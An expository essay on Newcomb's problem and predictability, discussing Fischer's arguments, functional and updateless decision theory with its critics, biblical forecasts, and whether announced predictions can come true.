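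Suppose the million is in the box. It is there in every world she can now bring about, and she gets $1,000 more in the one where she takes both boxes. If the million is not there, she still gets $1,000 more by taking both. So she should take both boxes. Fischer thinks this holds even if Horgan is right that the predictor would have forecast differently if she had been going to choose differently.

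Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, calls Fischer's argument ingenious but thinks it fails. Suppose the agent can take one box, and if she did, the predictor would have put the million in it. Suppose she can also take both, and if she did, the predictor would have left that box empty. She can bring about either world just by choosing the corresponding act, so she must have access both to a world with the million and to one without it, although only one of them shares the actual past. Carlson thinks Fischer can avoid this only by saying that the worlds open to her depend on what she chooses, which he finds very implausible.

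Fischer replies that a world that *would* be open to her if she chose differently need not be open to her now. He imagines that a traumatic experience in his youth has left him unable to pick up a snake. Picking one up would show that the experience had never happened, but it does not follow that he can now bring about a world in which it never happened.

The snake example shows that a backtracking counterfactual does not by itself give anyone an ability. But Fischer cannot pick up the snake, while Carlson assumes that the agent in Newcomb's problem can take either box or both. Fischer answers that even then, the world the agent can reach by choosing differently may not be the world that would exist if she did. This is consistent, but it gives up much of the argument's appeal, because she must then judge an act by something other than what would happen if she performed it. A one-boxer who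 accepts Horgan's reading has no obvious reason to judge acts that way.

### A choice with only one option

If the predictor is infallible, Fischer changes his advice and concludes that it is rational to take one box. If God expected the agent to take one box, no possible extension of the past has her taking both, and if God expected her to take both, none has her taking only one. She has only one available act under either forecast, so it has no alternative to dominate. She does not know which act is available, but she knows that she is much better off in the world where she takes one box.

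Jordan Howard Sobel agreed that the agent should take both boxes when the predictor is merely inerrant. But Fischer (2001), reviewing Sobel's *Puzzles for the Will*, reports that Sobel called his advice about an infallible predictor "doubly strange". Sobel thought it strange to ask what it is rational to choose when the agent has no choice. If he knew that one of two doors was sealed shut, he could wonder which door he would leave by and hope for the better prize, but he could not deliberate about it. He also argued that by Fischer's own principle, whatever the agent does is rational by default, because it is the only thing she can do.

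Fischer answers that *making* a choice does not require *having* a choice in the sense of having more than one possible act. Perhaps Sobel could not deliberate about which door to leave by, but he could still consider which door would be best to choose. As for rationality by default, Fischer points out that the agent does not know which act is possible, so she can only weigh the options her knowledge leaves open. Of these, one-boxing is better.

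This reply seems right that people can sensibly work out what to try when they do not know what they are able to do. But it is in tension with Fischer's argument for two-boxing, which counted only reasons found in worlds the agent can bring about. He now has her compare two worlds, one of which she cannot bring about. He can combine the two pieces of advice by telling her to follow dominance where it applies and compare her prospects only where it does not, but he then needs a reason to give dominance priority.

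(Sobel also corrected Fischer's claim that Nozick had suggested the difference between inerrant and infallible predictors. Fischer thanked him for revealing that he had underestimated his own originality.)

Craig and Fischer both recommend taking one box when God is the predictor, but they disagree about the agent's freedom. Craig thinks she could take both boxes, and that God would then have believed something else. Fischer thinks she cannot take both if God's beliefs are like human beliefs.

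### The money left on the table

Ahern accepted one-boxing as the right strategy against God but thought it came with "uncomfortable knowledge". An agent who settles on one box knows that there is $1,001,000 in front of her, yet afterward she has to say that she would not have got that sum by taking both boxes. An opponent will reply that she would have, because the money was there, and that if she could not have got it, she was not free to take both. Ahern thought cases like this helped to show that the dispute over foreknowledge and freedom is paradoxical by nature and so may never be settled.

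George Schlesinger objected to taking only one box by imagining a well-wisher who can see inside the opaque box. The well-wisher will always want the agent to take both. If taking one box is still in the agent's interest, then it is against her interest to follow someone who always advises what is in her interest. Schlesinger thought this was a contradiction.

Craig replies that the well-wisher is holding the contents of the box fixed. A well-wisher who knew that God had made the forecast would be pleased to see the million, because it would mean the agent was about to take only that box. If the box was empty, he would be sorry that she was about to take both. He would have nothing left to hope for in either case. Craig grants that the situation still feels strange, but he says this discomfort doesn't make it a paradox.

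This answer is much weaker if the predictor can make mistakes. A well-wisher who sees the million then knows that the agent will probably take one box but might take both. He can sensibly hope that she takes both, since she would leave with another $1,000. So infallibility affects the two-boxer's argument, though it is less clear whether it should change what the agent does.

### From 99% to 100%

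We can test this by making the predictor gradually better. The table assumes that it is equally good at forecasting both choices:

| Predictor | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Fischer's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time | $990,000 | $11,000 | Both boxes |
| Right 99.9999% of the time | $999,999 | $1,001 | Both boxes |
| Always right, but could be wrong | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Both boxes |
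| Could not be wrong | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One box |

Evidential decision theory recommends one box in every row. Lewis, Gibbard and Harper recommend both boxes even if the agent is sure that the predictor is right and that she will therefore get only $1,000. Neither position changes when the predictor's accuracy reaches 100%.

A change at that point would be hard to defend, because going from 99.9999% to 100% increases one-boxing's lead by only $2, from $998,998 to $999,000. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think it matters whether the predictor is certain to be correct, and that the intuition comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. People overvalue certainty in other choices too. They often pay more to raise a chance of winning from 99% to 100% than from 50% to 51%, though the expected gain is the same.

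This criticism does not quite apply to Fischer, because his advice depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how often the predictor succeeds. He recommends taking both boxes even if the predictor is always right, and taking one box only if the predictor could not have been wrong.

But in the last two rows of the table, every one-boxer leaves with $1,000,000 and every two-boxer with $1,000. An agent who knows that the predictor is inerrant knows that she will not leave with $1,001,000. Oddly, Fischer thinks she should still give up an expected $999,000 because that outcome is possible, but not if it were impossible. He can fairly say that being certain not to do something is different from being unable to do it, but it is harder to see why that difference should be worth $999,000 to her.

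She also couldn't tell from the record which kind of predictor she faces. Suppose she follows Fischer but is unsure whether the predictor is infallible. One simple approach is to weigh the $999,000 she would gain by one-boxing if it is infallible against the $1,000 she would lose by one-boxing if it is not. One-boxing then comes out ahead if she thinks the chance that the predictor is infallible is greater than 1 in 1,000.

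### Machines that could be wrong

No AI predictor is infallible. A memory error can corrupt its forecast, or the agent can receive information that the predictor did not expect. A perfect record would not prove a predictor infallible, because after a million correct forecasts in a row, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows an error rate of about three in a million.

Plantinga's deductive argument therefore does not carry over to AI. Someone could replace step 1 with the claim that the machine would probably have forecast two-boxing if the agent had been going to take both boxes. But whether that is true depends on how the machine makes its forecasts, not just on how accurate they are.

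Fischer's case for one-boxing does not apply to machines either, because it requires a predictor that cannot err. He would advise taking both boxes from any machine, however accurate. Lewis would too, as long as the choice did not causally affect the forecast. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he allowed the predictive process, such as simulating the agent with a replica, to run before, during or after the choice.

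Fischer's reasoning might still favor one box for some AI agents. He holds that if earlier causes fully determine what people do, they cannot do otherwise. A program that uses no random numbers and runs on a working computer seems to be in this position, because its code and inputs allow only one act. If so, the dominance argument fails for the program just as it does for someone facing an infallible God. It would fail even if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, and taking one box would still have the higher expected value, $600,000 compared with $401,000 for taking both.

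But this reasoning applies too widely. In the smoking-gene example, if earlier causes determined whether a smoker would quit, it would also imply that she should quit whenever quitting was good evidence that she lacked the gene. Fischer would need some other reason to treat her differently from the program, since neither could do otherwise.

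## Should one choose a policy instead of a single act?

A smoker who may carry a gene may have only one possible act, and so may a program that faces a predictor. But whether the smoker has the gene does not depend on how the smoker reasons, whereas the predictor may have made its forecast by working through the program's reasoning. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) base a theory of choice on this difference. An agent who follows their theory asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where someone runs or models that procedure.

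### Varying the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If someone types 6288 + 1048 into each, both show 7336. They agree because they compute the same sum, even though neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent reaches the same answer as the agent because both work out the same decision.

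An agent who uses functional decision theory chooses in four steps:

1. She treats her decision as the output of a procedure that takes her beliefs and goals as inputs.
2. She works out what depends on that output. In Newcomb's problem, this includes her act, the forecast and, through the forecast, the contents of the opaque box.
3. For each option, she supposes that the procedure produces it, changes everything that depends on the output to match, and leaves everything else alone.
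4. She compares the expected payoffs and picks the best option.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the million is 99% likely to be there if the output is "one box" and 1% likely if it is "both boxes". The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so she takes one box.

An agent who reasons this way leaves the other $1,000, even though she is nearly sure that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she cannot treat the million as fixed while she considers taking both boxes, because she would have to imagine her procedure giving one answer in her own head and another in an accurate model of it.

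So far, the calculations in functional decision theory match those in evidential decision theory, but the verdicts differ on the smoking gene, at least if we set the tickle defense aside. A different output would not change the smoker's genes, so functional decision theory permits smoking, as causal decision theory does. Yudkowsky and Soares support these two verdicts, one-boxing and smoking, with a thought experiment about contracts. Before the forecast, a causal decision theorist would gladly sign a binding contract to take one box, because signing would influence the predictor, but she would not sign one to give up smoking, because signing would not influence the gene. This shows that the two problems differ, though a two-boxer can reply that it is too late to sign anything once the predictor has filled the box.

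A case about cosmic rays separates the theories more clearly. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 medical check. If she is already almost certain of taking the $1, taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray has hit her. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends the $1. Functional and causal decision theory both recommend the $100, since her choice does not affect whether a ray hits her. The example depends on her odd expectation, but it shows why someone might want to ignore some correlations and not others.

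### When both boxes are transparent

Functional decision theory's advice is more surprising in Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if it forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If she sees the million, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory does too, because her choice can no longer give her evidence about what is in the box. Functional decision theory still recommends leaving the $1,000.

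The reason is easier to see if she chooses a policy, a rule that says in advance what to do in each situation that may arise. There are four possible policies here, and with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, their expected payoffs are:

| If the million is there | If it is not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
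| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

The first policy is best, so she leaves the $1,000 when she sees the million. (The predictor's rule needs careful wording. If it had to forecast simply how many boxes she would take, Neal points out, an agent with the last policy would make every forecast wrong.)

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of their theory that compares policies in this way. In updateless decision theory, a close relative, the agent ranks policies using the probabilities she had before any information arrived, then carries out the best one. She can still act on what she learns. If she discovers that she prefers hummus to avocado, she should order the hummus sandwich, because "order whichever you turn out to like" was already a better policy than "order avocado". Updateless choice differs from ordinary choice only when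 what she would do in one situation affects how likely she is to get into it, or what happens to her in other situations.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to a policy in advance, it is also rational to act as if one had. They consider the case equivalent to that of a stranded hitchhiker whose rescue depends on whether he would later pay for it. They add that an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the million, which is odd for a rational person to want.

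### Dependence without backward causation

Yudkowsky and Soares, like dependence theorists such as Merricks and Swenson, hold that an earlier forecast can depend on a decision without backward causation. When it does, they think we should not treat the forecast as fixed.

Dependence theorists and functional decision theorists disagree about what links the forecast to the decision. Dependence theorists hold that God's belief depends on a truth about the future. Functional decision theorists hold that the predictor examined the same procedure that the agent later uses to choose, so the predictor does not need to know the future and can sometimes be wrong.

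The forecast may be about a situation the agent never faces. With transparent boxes, the predictor forecasts what she would do if she saw the million, and if it expects her to take both boxes, she will probably never see it. Such a forecast is closer to Molina's middle knowledge than to simple foreknowledge, except that here the agent's decision procedure is what makes it true that she would act that way.

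In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) explores a more literal way in which the past might depend on present choices. He distinguishes large-scale facts about the past, such as whether a dinosaur kicked a particular stone, from microscopic ones, such as the quantum state of a photon that hit the dinosaur's tail. He accepts that nobody can now change the large-scale facts, but he suggests that our choices may help select among many microscopic pasts consistent with them. This resembles Ockham's exemption for soft facts, but it would not help a one-boxer, because whether a box contains a million dollars is a large-scale fact.

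### Might the agent be the simulation?

Aaronson's own reason for taking one box is different. A person could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. He concludes that a reliable predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to a second copy of her. She then cannot rule out that she is that copy, which gives her the same causal reason to take one box as in Neal's argument.

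Aaronson thought of this argument around 2002. Neal reached it independently in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He also suggested that a simulated person might care about money she will never receive because she may have been planning to give it to charity.

Neal later used causal decision theory to calculate a $499,500 advantage for taking one box. Under evidential decision theory, the advantage is $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy, or nearly twice as much. Neal explains that causal decision theory counts the effect of only one decision, although two versions of the agent are deciding and each contributes $499,500. Functional decision theory varies both decisions together, so with a nearly perfect simulation it also gives about $999,000.

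The argument can also work with transparent boxes. If the predictor shows its simulation two full boxes, an agent who sees the million may still be the simulation, so she has a causal reason to leave the $1,000.

One might object that Aaronson overstates how much the predictor needs to know. A person could base her choice on a friend's name, but most people don't, and a predictor may be right about most of them without copying anyone. His argument is strongest when the predictor is so accurate that it must be right even about people who choose for unusual reasons.

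Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. Suppose the agent and her simulations each randomize independently, with the same odds. The best policy is then to take one box about 99.983% of the time. If a single simulation takes both boxes, the other two outvote it, and the original occasionally collects an extra $1,000 by taking both. The expected payoff is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always taking one box. Neal thinks this gain refutes the idea that the original and the simulations are one person who must always make the same choice. It is less of a problem for functional decision theory, since the agent can still choose the odds once for all her copies.

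### What if a fixed procedure gave a different output?

Theologians who defend Jones's freedom believe that it is possible, in the ordinary sense, for him not to mow. But a fixed procedure that outputs "one box" for certain inputs cannot give any other output for them, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal 7337. Functional decision theory requires the agent to suppose such impossibilities and work out what would follow.

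The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for a journal, whose editors rejected it. Levinstein and Soares later presented the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in The Journal of Philosophy. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that mathematicians suppose something impossible in order to derive a contradiction, and that anything follows from a contradiction. Supposing that the procedure had recommended both boxes would then imply that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

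Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They reply that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. This is only partly reassuring, because the mathematician does not know which is the contradiction, whereas an agent who understands the theory is almost certain that it recommends one box.

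Researchers have methods for inferring causes from observation and experiment, but *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that they have none for detecting dependence on a shared procedure from raw data. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already knows what depends on what.

Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box," which is possible. But we would then have to specify what else would be true of such an agent. If a smoker supposes that she is the kind of person who abstains, should she also suppose that she lacks the gene? If so, the theory would lose its advantage over evidential decision theory.

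Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless choice, answers that rival theories have the same difficulty. A program may be able to prove what it will do, and under any theory it then has to consider alternatives it knows to be impossible.

### A model or a mere correlate?

The philosopher William MacAskill raises another problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, so a predictor who knows only the agent's nationality can do better than chance without modelling how she reasons. MacAskill argues that functional decision theory would treat the link between her choice and the prediction as a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and cancer in the gene example, and recommend taking both boxes. He thinks most realistic predictors would work in a similar way, so the theory would rarely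 recommend taking one box, even though that recommendation was supposed to motivate it.

In comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski replies that taking one box is not obviously right against such a weak predictor. He also suggests that the dependence may be partial. For example, perhaps a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they reason about the boxes. An agent who read it could then suppose that if she had chosen differently, they would all have done so too, though this might not be enough to change the forecast.

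If Demski's first reply is right, functional decision theory agrees with causal decision theory about Neal's predictor that uses data on groups. By Neal's and Aaronson's argument, the two also agree when the predictor runs a simulation that the agent might be. They disagree about intermediate cases, such as a predictor that works out the agent's reasoning with notes on scratch paper. Yudkowsky and Soares count the notes as a model of her decision procedure, but she can hardly suppose that she might be the notes, so the argument about simulations doesn't carry over.

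MacAskill objects that there is no sharp line between a mere correlate of a choice and a model of it. If we gradually made the gene more like a predictor, a tiny physical change would at some point flip functional decision theory's advice. Demski answers that any theory's advice flips when one option's expected value overtakes another's. That is true, but small changes in probability usually change expected values gradually. Functional decision theory would avoid a sudden jump in these values only if dependence came in degrees, as in the fairy-tale example.

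It may also be unclear whether two systems run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It computes something different from ours if its minus sign marks negative numbers, but does the same sums in another notation if the sign marks positive ones. He concludes that whether the two calculators run the same procedure depends on how we interpret the symbols. Demski accepts that this is a serious difficulty, but thinks we need facts about which computations are happening for other reasons too, for instance to say which systems can suffer.

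### A live bomb

A policy that is best in advance may require an act that is plainly bad when the time comes. In MacAskill's example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if it forecast that she would take the right one. She can see the bomb, and she can read in a note that the predictor expected her to take the right box. She will never face another predictor.

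According to MacAskill, under functional decision theory she should take the bomb. An agent whose policy is to go left even when she sees a bomb will almost certainly never see one, and she saves $100. In advance, this policy is better unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill thinks it is absurd to follow the policy once she sees the bomb. He argues that someone who is certain what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best outcome.

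Demski compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a good bet, with overwhelmingly favorable odds, and lost. Unlike the gambler, who has nothing left to decide, the agent can still save her life for $100.

Another commenter argues that the answer depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, then an agent who does see one knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even an updateless agent can go right. If it saw a bomb, the agent may herself be the simulation. An agent who cared about her copies might then go left for their sake, but one who cared only about herself should go right. The commenter concedes that updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, a limitation that may matter more for humans than for AI systems designed without such selfishness.

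Schwarz's counterexample to functional decision theory does not need a predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he is glad to exist. So under the theory he should have children, even though he already exists and would go on existing if he had none.

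Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdicts from neutral premises. MacAskill proposes that causal decision theorists evaluate acts and character separately. They can then say that it is best to be the kind of person who cooperates, if others can tell, but that a particular act of cooperation is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory is worse if, by its own standards, people should become agents who do not follow it.

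### Which theory would leave people better off?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow their theory earn more than those who follow its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem itself. They admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz and MacAskill object that the claim depends on which agents one compares, since among agents who already see a million dollars in front of them, those who take both boxes leave with more.

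In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026), the statistician Arvid Sjölander proposes an explicit measure for decision theories, the average amount people would earn if a policymaker could get everyone to follow a given theory, for example through education. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision theory may affect the forecast even though her act does not. The predictor might, for instance, observe eye movements or brain activity that depend on which theory she follows.

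Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if everyone follows causal instead of evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists gain the visible $1,000 but lose Δ × $1,000,000 on average. They do better only if Δ is below 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, teaching people a theory does not change its forecasts, so Δ is zero and two-boxers earn $1,000 more. If Δ is 0.01, one-boxers earn $9,000 more on average.

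Sjölander also considers theories on which people should randomize. The best chance of taking both boxes may be the one at which a small increase in it raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by exactly a thousandth of that increase. Neal's example with three simulations meets this condition.

Sjölander does not rank functional decision theory separately, but under his assumptions all theories that always recommend the same choice earn the same amount. Functional decision theory should therefore do as well as the better of its two rivals when the predictor either models the agent's reasoning accurately or uses only her age, sex and education. It may do worse when the predictor uses eye movements. If following a theory changes those movements, Δ may be large even though the predictor does not model anyone's reasoning. On MacAskill's reading, functional decision theorists would then take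 both boxes and usually get only $1,000.

Sjölander's measure helps someone decide which theory to teach before the predictor examines anyone, but it does not settle which boxes to take afterward. A causal decision theorist can agree that schools should teach one-boxing when Δ is large and still take both boxes once the predictor has filled them.

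## What happens when the forecast is told to the person it is about?

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that there is a forecast but not what it is. Rennick (2015), in *Foreknowledge, fate and freedom*, distinguishes this case from one in which the agent has no idea that anyone has foreseen their act, and from one in which the agent knows exactly what was foreseen. An agent who sees the million in a transparent box is close to knowing the forecast.

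### Keilah, Nineveh and Peter

The Bible contains several forecasts that were told to the people they concerned, and not all of them came true. In 1 Samuel 23, David has just rescued the town of Keilah from the Philistines when he hears that King Saul plans to besiege it and capture him. Using an ephod, apparently an instrument of divination that answered yes or no, he asks God whether Saul will come and whether the men of Keilah will surrender him. God answers yes to both questions. David then leaves with his men, so Saul never besieges the town and the townsmen never surrender him.

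Both answers were false if read as flat predictions. Theologians have therefore read them as conditionals: if David stayed, Saul would besiege Keilah, and if that happened, the townsmen would hand David over. On this reading, God seems to know about choices that nobody ever made. According to *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (Adams, 1977), the passage was a favorite proof text of the Jesuits who defended middle knowledge, God's knowledge of what each free agent would do in any circumstance.

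The Jesuits had to assume, however, that Saul and the townsmen would have acted freely in Molina's sense, meaning that nothing would have settled their choices in advance. The story does not say so. Ligonier (2013), a Calvinist ministry, notes that Molina's opponents understood human freedom as compatible with God decreeing everything that happens. Those opponents could explain God's answers to David by what God would have decreed. Some Calvinists have tried to adopt middle knowledge, but *God and Counterfactuals* (Postiff, 2025) finds serious shortcomings in their version too, particularly in how it explains God's knowledge of such conditionals.

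Adams's objection that nothing makes such conditionals true applies to both answers David received. The Jesuit Francisco Suárez thought that one of two statements had to be true: if David stayed, Saul would besiege the town, or if David stayed, Saul would not. Adams sides with a Dominican opponent, Diego Álvarez, who pointed out that someone can deny the first statement without accepting the second, since perhaps Saul might or might not have come. Saul's intentions and the townsmen's character support only the claim that they would probably have acted as God said. Adams adds that this was enough for David to act on if he was prudent. A well-placed spy could therefore have given him equally good advice.

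Jonah also stated no condition when he warned Nineveh that it would fall in forty days. The people fasted and gave up their evil ways, God spared them, and Jonah was furious because he had suspected that God would. Commentators commonly supply a condition, such as "unless you repent", and the book of Jeremiah gives a general rule of this kind for God's threats against nations. David had asked for information so that he could change his plans, whereas Jonah's announcement led the people of Nineveh to change the behavior that had provoked the threat.

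Jesus's prediction about Peter was unconditional, and it came true. Jesus told Peter that before the cock crowed, Peter would deny three times that he knew him. Peter swore that he would die first. That night, when bystanders asked whether he was one of Jesus's followers, Peter denied it three times. He remembered the prediction only when he heard the cock crow.

A person can hear a forecast of his own act, want to prove it wrong and still fulfill it. He can also believe the forecast without having decided to do the act. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predicting that you will lose a match from deciding to throw it, though you expect to lose in both cases. Peter could have believed Jesus's forecast and still resolved not to deny him.

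Incomplete forecasts can even come true because of what people do to avoid them. In the Greek legend, an oracle warns Laius that his son will kill him, so he abandons the infant Oedipus. Oedipus grows up without knowing who his father is, meets him on the road and kills him. Laius did not know what to do differently because he did not know which of his acts would lead to his death.

Van Inwagen's stone slab, on which a timeless God has carved a statement of someone's future act, might leave no such gaps. Suppose the slab stands beside Jones's lawn and reads "Jones will mow this lawn on Saturday." What happens if Jones reads it on Friday and decides not to mow?

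### A hearer who does the opposite

Whether an announced yes-or-no forecast can be right depends on how the hearer would respond to each possible announcement. If someone is choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast, there are only four patterns:

| | Told "porridge" | Told "prunes" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants porridge regardless | Porridge | Porridge | "Porridge" |
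| Wants prunes regardless | Prunes | Prunes | "Prunes" |
| Goes along with the forecast | Porridge | Prunes | Either |
| Does the opposite | Prunes | Porridge | Neither |

No announced forecast can be right about a person in the last row. Machines can behave the same way. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a device that turns on its green light when someone enters the prediction "Red", and its red light when someone enters "Green". *Fixed points and free will* gives a simpler example, a program that reads a 0 or 1 and prints the other digit.

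The limit applies to God as well, because it doesn't depend on how much the predictor knows. If Jones would do the opposite of whatever was written on the slab, God could not show him a true forecast of whether he would mow. God could still know what Jones would do and leave the slab blank. Dorst likewise points out that an intelligence watching from outside the universe could predict which light the device will turn on, because nobody would enter that prediction into the device.

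The British neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* that a prediction of your choice, once shown to you, is "merely an invitation to choose how to act". Suppose an observer works out from the state of your brain that you will choose porridge, and shows you this prediction. Reading it changes your brain, so the prediction is now based on a state you are no longer in. The observer could try to allow for the change, but the revised prediction would have a different effect and need another revision, and so on forever. MacKay credited the basic point to the philosopher Karl Popper. He accepted that a prediction the observer kept secret might well be correct.

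MacKay thought this was all the freedom that moral responsibility requires. A sneeze is involuntary because, once it is far enough along, someone could tell you it was coming and you could not stop it. But if someone tells you what you will eat for breakfast, you can eat something else, even if physical causes in your brain fully determine what you will eat.

But the regress does not show that every announced prediction of a voluntary act must fail. A person who loves porridge may choose it whatever she reads, so the forecast "porridge" is correct both before and after she reads it. MacKay can answer that she had the power to choose prunes. That may be true, but the forecast is guaranteed to be wrong only if she is *disposed* to defy it. Dorst's device has that disposition without being free in any interesting sense, so this kind of unpredictability is probably not what makes an act voluntary.

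### Working out the forecast for oneself

A predictor can avoid the problem by keeping quiet, unless the agent can work out the forecast for herself. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a "contrapredictive" chooser, who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets. She knows everything about herself that the predictor knows, and she has time to draw the same conclusions from it. His proof runs roughly as follows:

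1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will choose a certain option.
2. She has the same information, so she works this out too.
3. She therefore chooses something else.
4. So the information either contains a mistake or does not imply any particular choice.

Such a chooser can do better than by tossing a coin between two options, which would leave the predictor right half the time. But Scriven notes that the number of predictors she can prove wrong is one less than the number of her options. If she has two options and two predictors disagree about which she will choose, one of them will be right.

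Scriven thought he had found an unpredictability in human behavior as deep as the unprovability Kurt Gödel found in mathematics. More information would make new predictions possible but would also create new cases that nobody could predict. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that a free agent's choice may be impossible to predict, even with full information about her and no randomness in how she decides.

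David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a hidden assumption in Scriven's proof. The predictor has to calculate what the chooser will do, including the results of her own calculations. She has to calculate what the predictor will conclude. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that both of them may not be able to finish. Suppose that the predictor needs to do twice as much calculation as the chooser, and she needs to do twice as much as the predictor. However much time they have, at least one of them will fall short. (If each needed only ten units of calculation plus half of whatever the other did, both could finish with twenty units.)

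If only the predictor finishes its calculation, the chooser cannot work out which forecast to defy, and the forecast is correct. If the predictor does not finish, it can only guess. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a chooser who defeats it. But Scriven's argument needs there to be one possible chooser who defeats every predictor, and they see no reason to believe that. Scriven could give the chooser unlimited time, but if the predictor had unlimited time too, both might calculate forever.

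Their reply seems right about secret forecasts, where success may depend on whether the predictor or the person has more computing power. It doesn't work for announced forecasts, because the person needs almost no calculation to read the answer.

### Announcing a percentage

A forecaster who has to announce something has more room if it can give a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose Jones dislikes being predictable, and that when the announced chance that he will mow is p, the real chance is:

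f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

If the forecaster announces 0%, there is a 90% chance that Jones will mow, and if it announces 100%, there is a 30% chance. Assuming the chance falls linearly between these points, announcing p makes it f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. The announcement is correct if f(p) = p, and mathematicians call such a value of p a fixed point. This requires 1.6p = 0.9, so p = 0.5625. If the forecaster announces 56.25%, the chance is 56.25%, even though Jones has read the figure and reacted to it.

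MacKay's regress occurs here too, but it converges. If the forecaster announces 90%, the real chance is 36%. If it corrects the announcement to 36%, the real chance rises to 68.4%. Further corrections give about 49%, 61% and 54%, approaching 56.25%.

In 1954 work on social science, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that the example generalizes. If the real chance changes continuously with the announced one, at least one announcement is correct. As the announced chance p goes from 0 to 1, the graph of the real chance f(p) starts on or above the diagonal, where the two are equal, and ends on or below it. Because the graph has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

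If the chance that Jones will mow jumps at some announced figure, there may be no correct announcement. Suppose the chance is 90% when the announced figure is 50% or less, and 10% when the figure is higher. Then any announcement up to 50% is too low, and any above 50% is too high.

Scriven expected someone to suggest that the predictor could forecast percentages. He answered that if the predictor concludes that the chooser will pick from a certain group of options r% of the time, she can do so (100 − r)% of the time instead. But this rule has a fixed point at 50%, so a forecast of 50% would come true. To falsify every possible figure, she needs a discontinuous rule.

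A single person may well have such a rule. If what Jones does depends only on the figure he reads, then for each figure he either mows or doesn't, so the chance that he mows can only jump between 0 and 1. A smooth response makes more sense if his decision is partly random, or if the forecaster doesn't know how sensitive he is to the figure. It also makes sense for a large group whose members react at different points, such as drivers reading a traffic forecast.

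### What the forecaster has to know

Simon asked whether an election poll could be correct after voters had reacted to it, while Grunberg and Modigliani studied forecasts of market prices. A correct forecast may exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know how prices would respond to each possible announcement, including how much suppliers would believe it.

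Knowing what a person would do if told a forecast is conditional knowledge, like knowing what Saul would do if David stayed in Keilah, so simple foreknowledge would not supply it. But Adams's objection to middle knowledge does not rule it out, because the forecaster only needs to know what people would *probably* do.

A correct forecast may also not always exist in practice. Grunberg and Modigliani defended their theorem in *Reflexive Prediction* against a philosopher who they thought had misunderstood it. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

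Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging. In it, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers" do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how much people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when a private one could not be. For example, a trusted forecaster who predicts a bank run may be right only because depositors heard the prediction.

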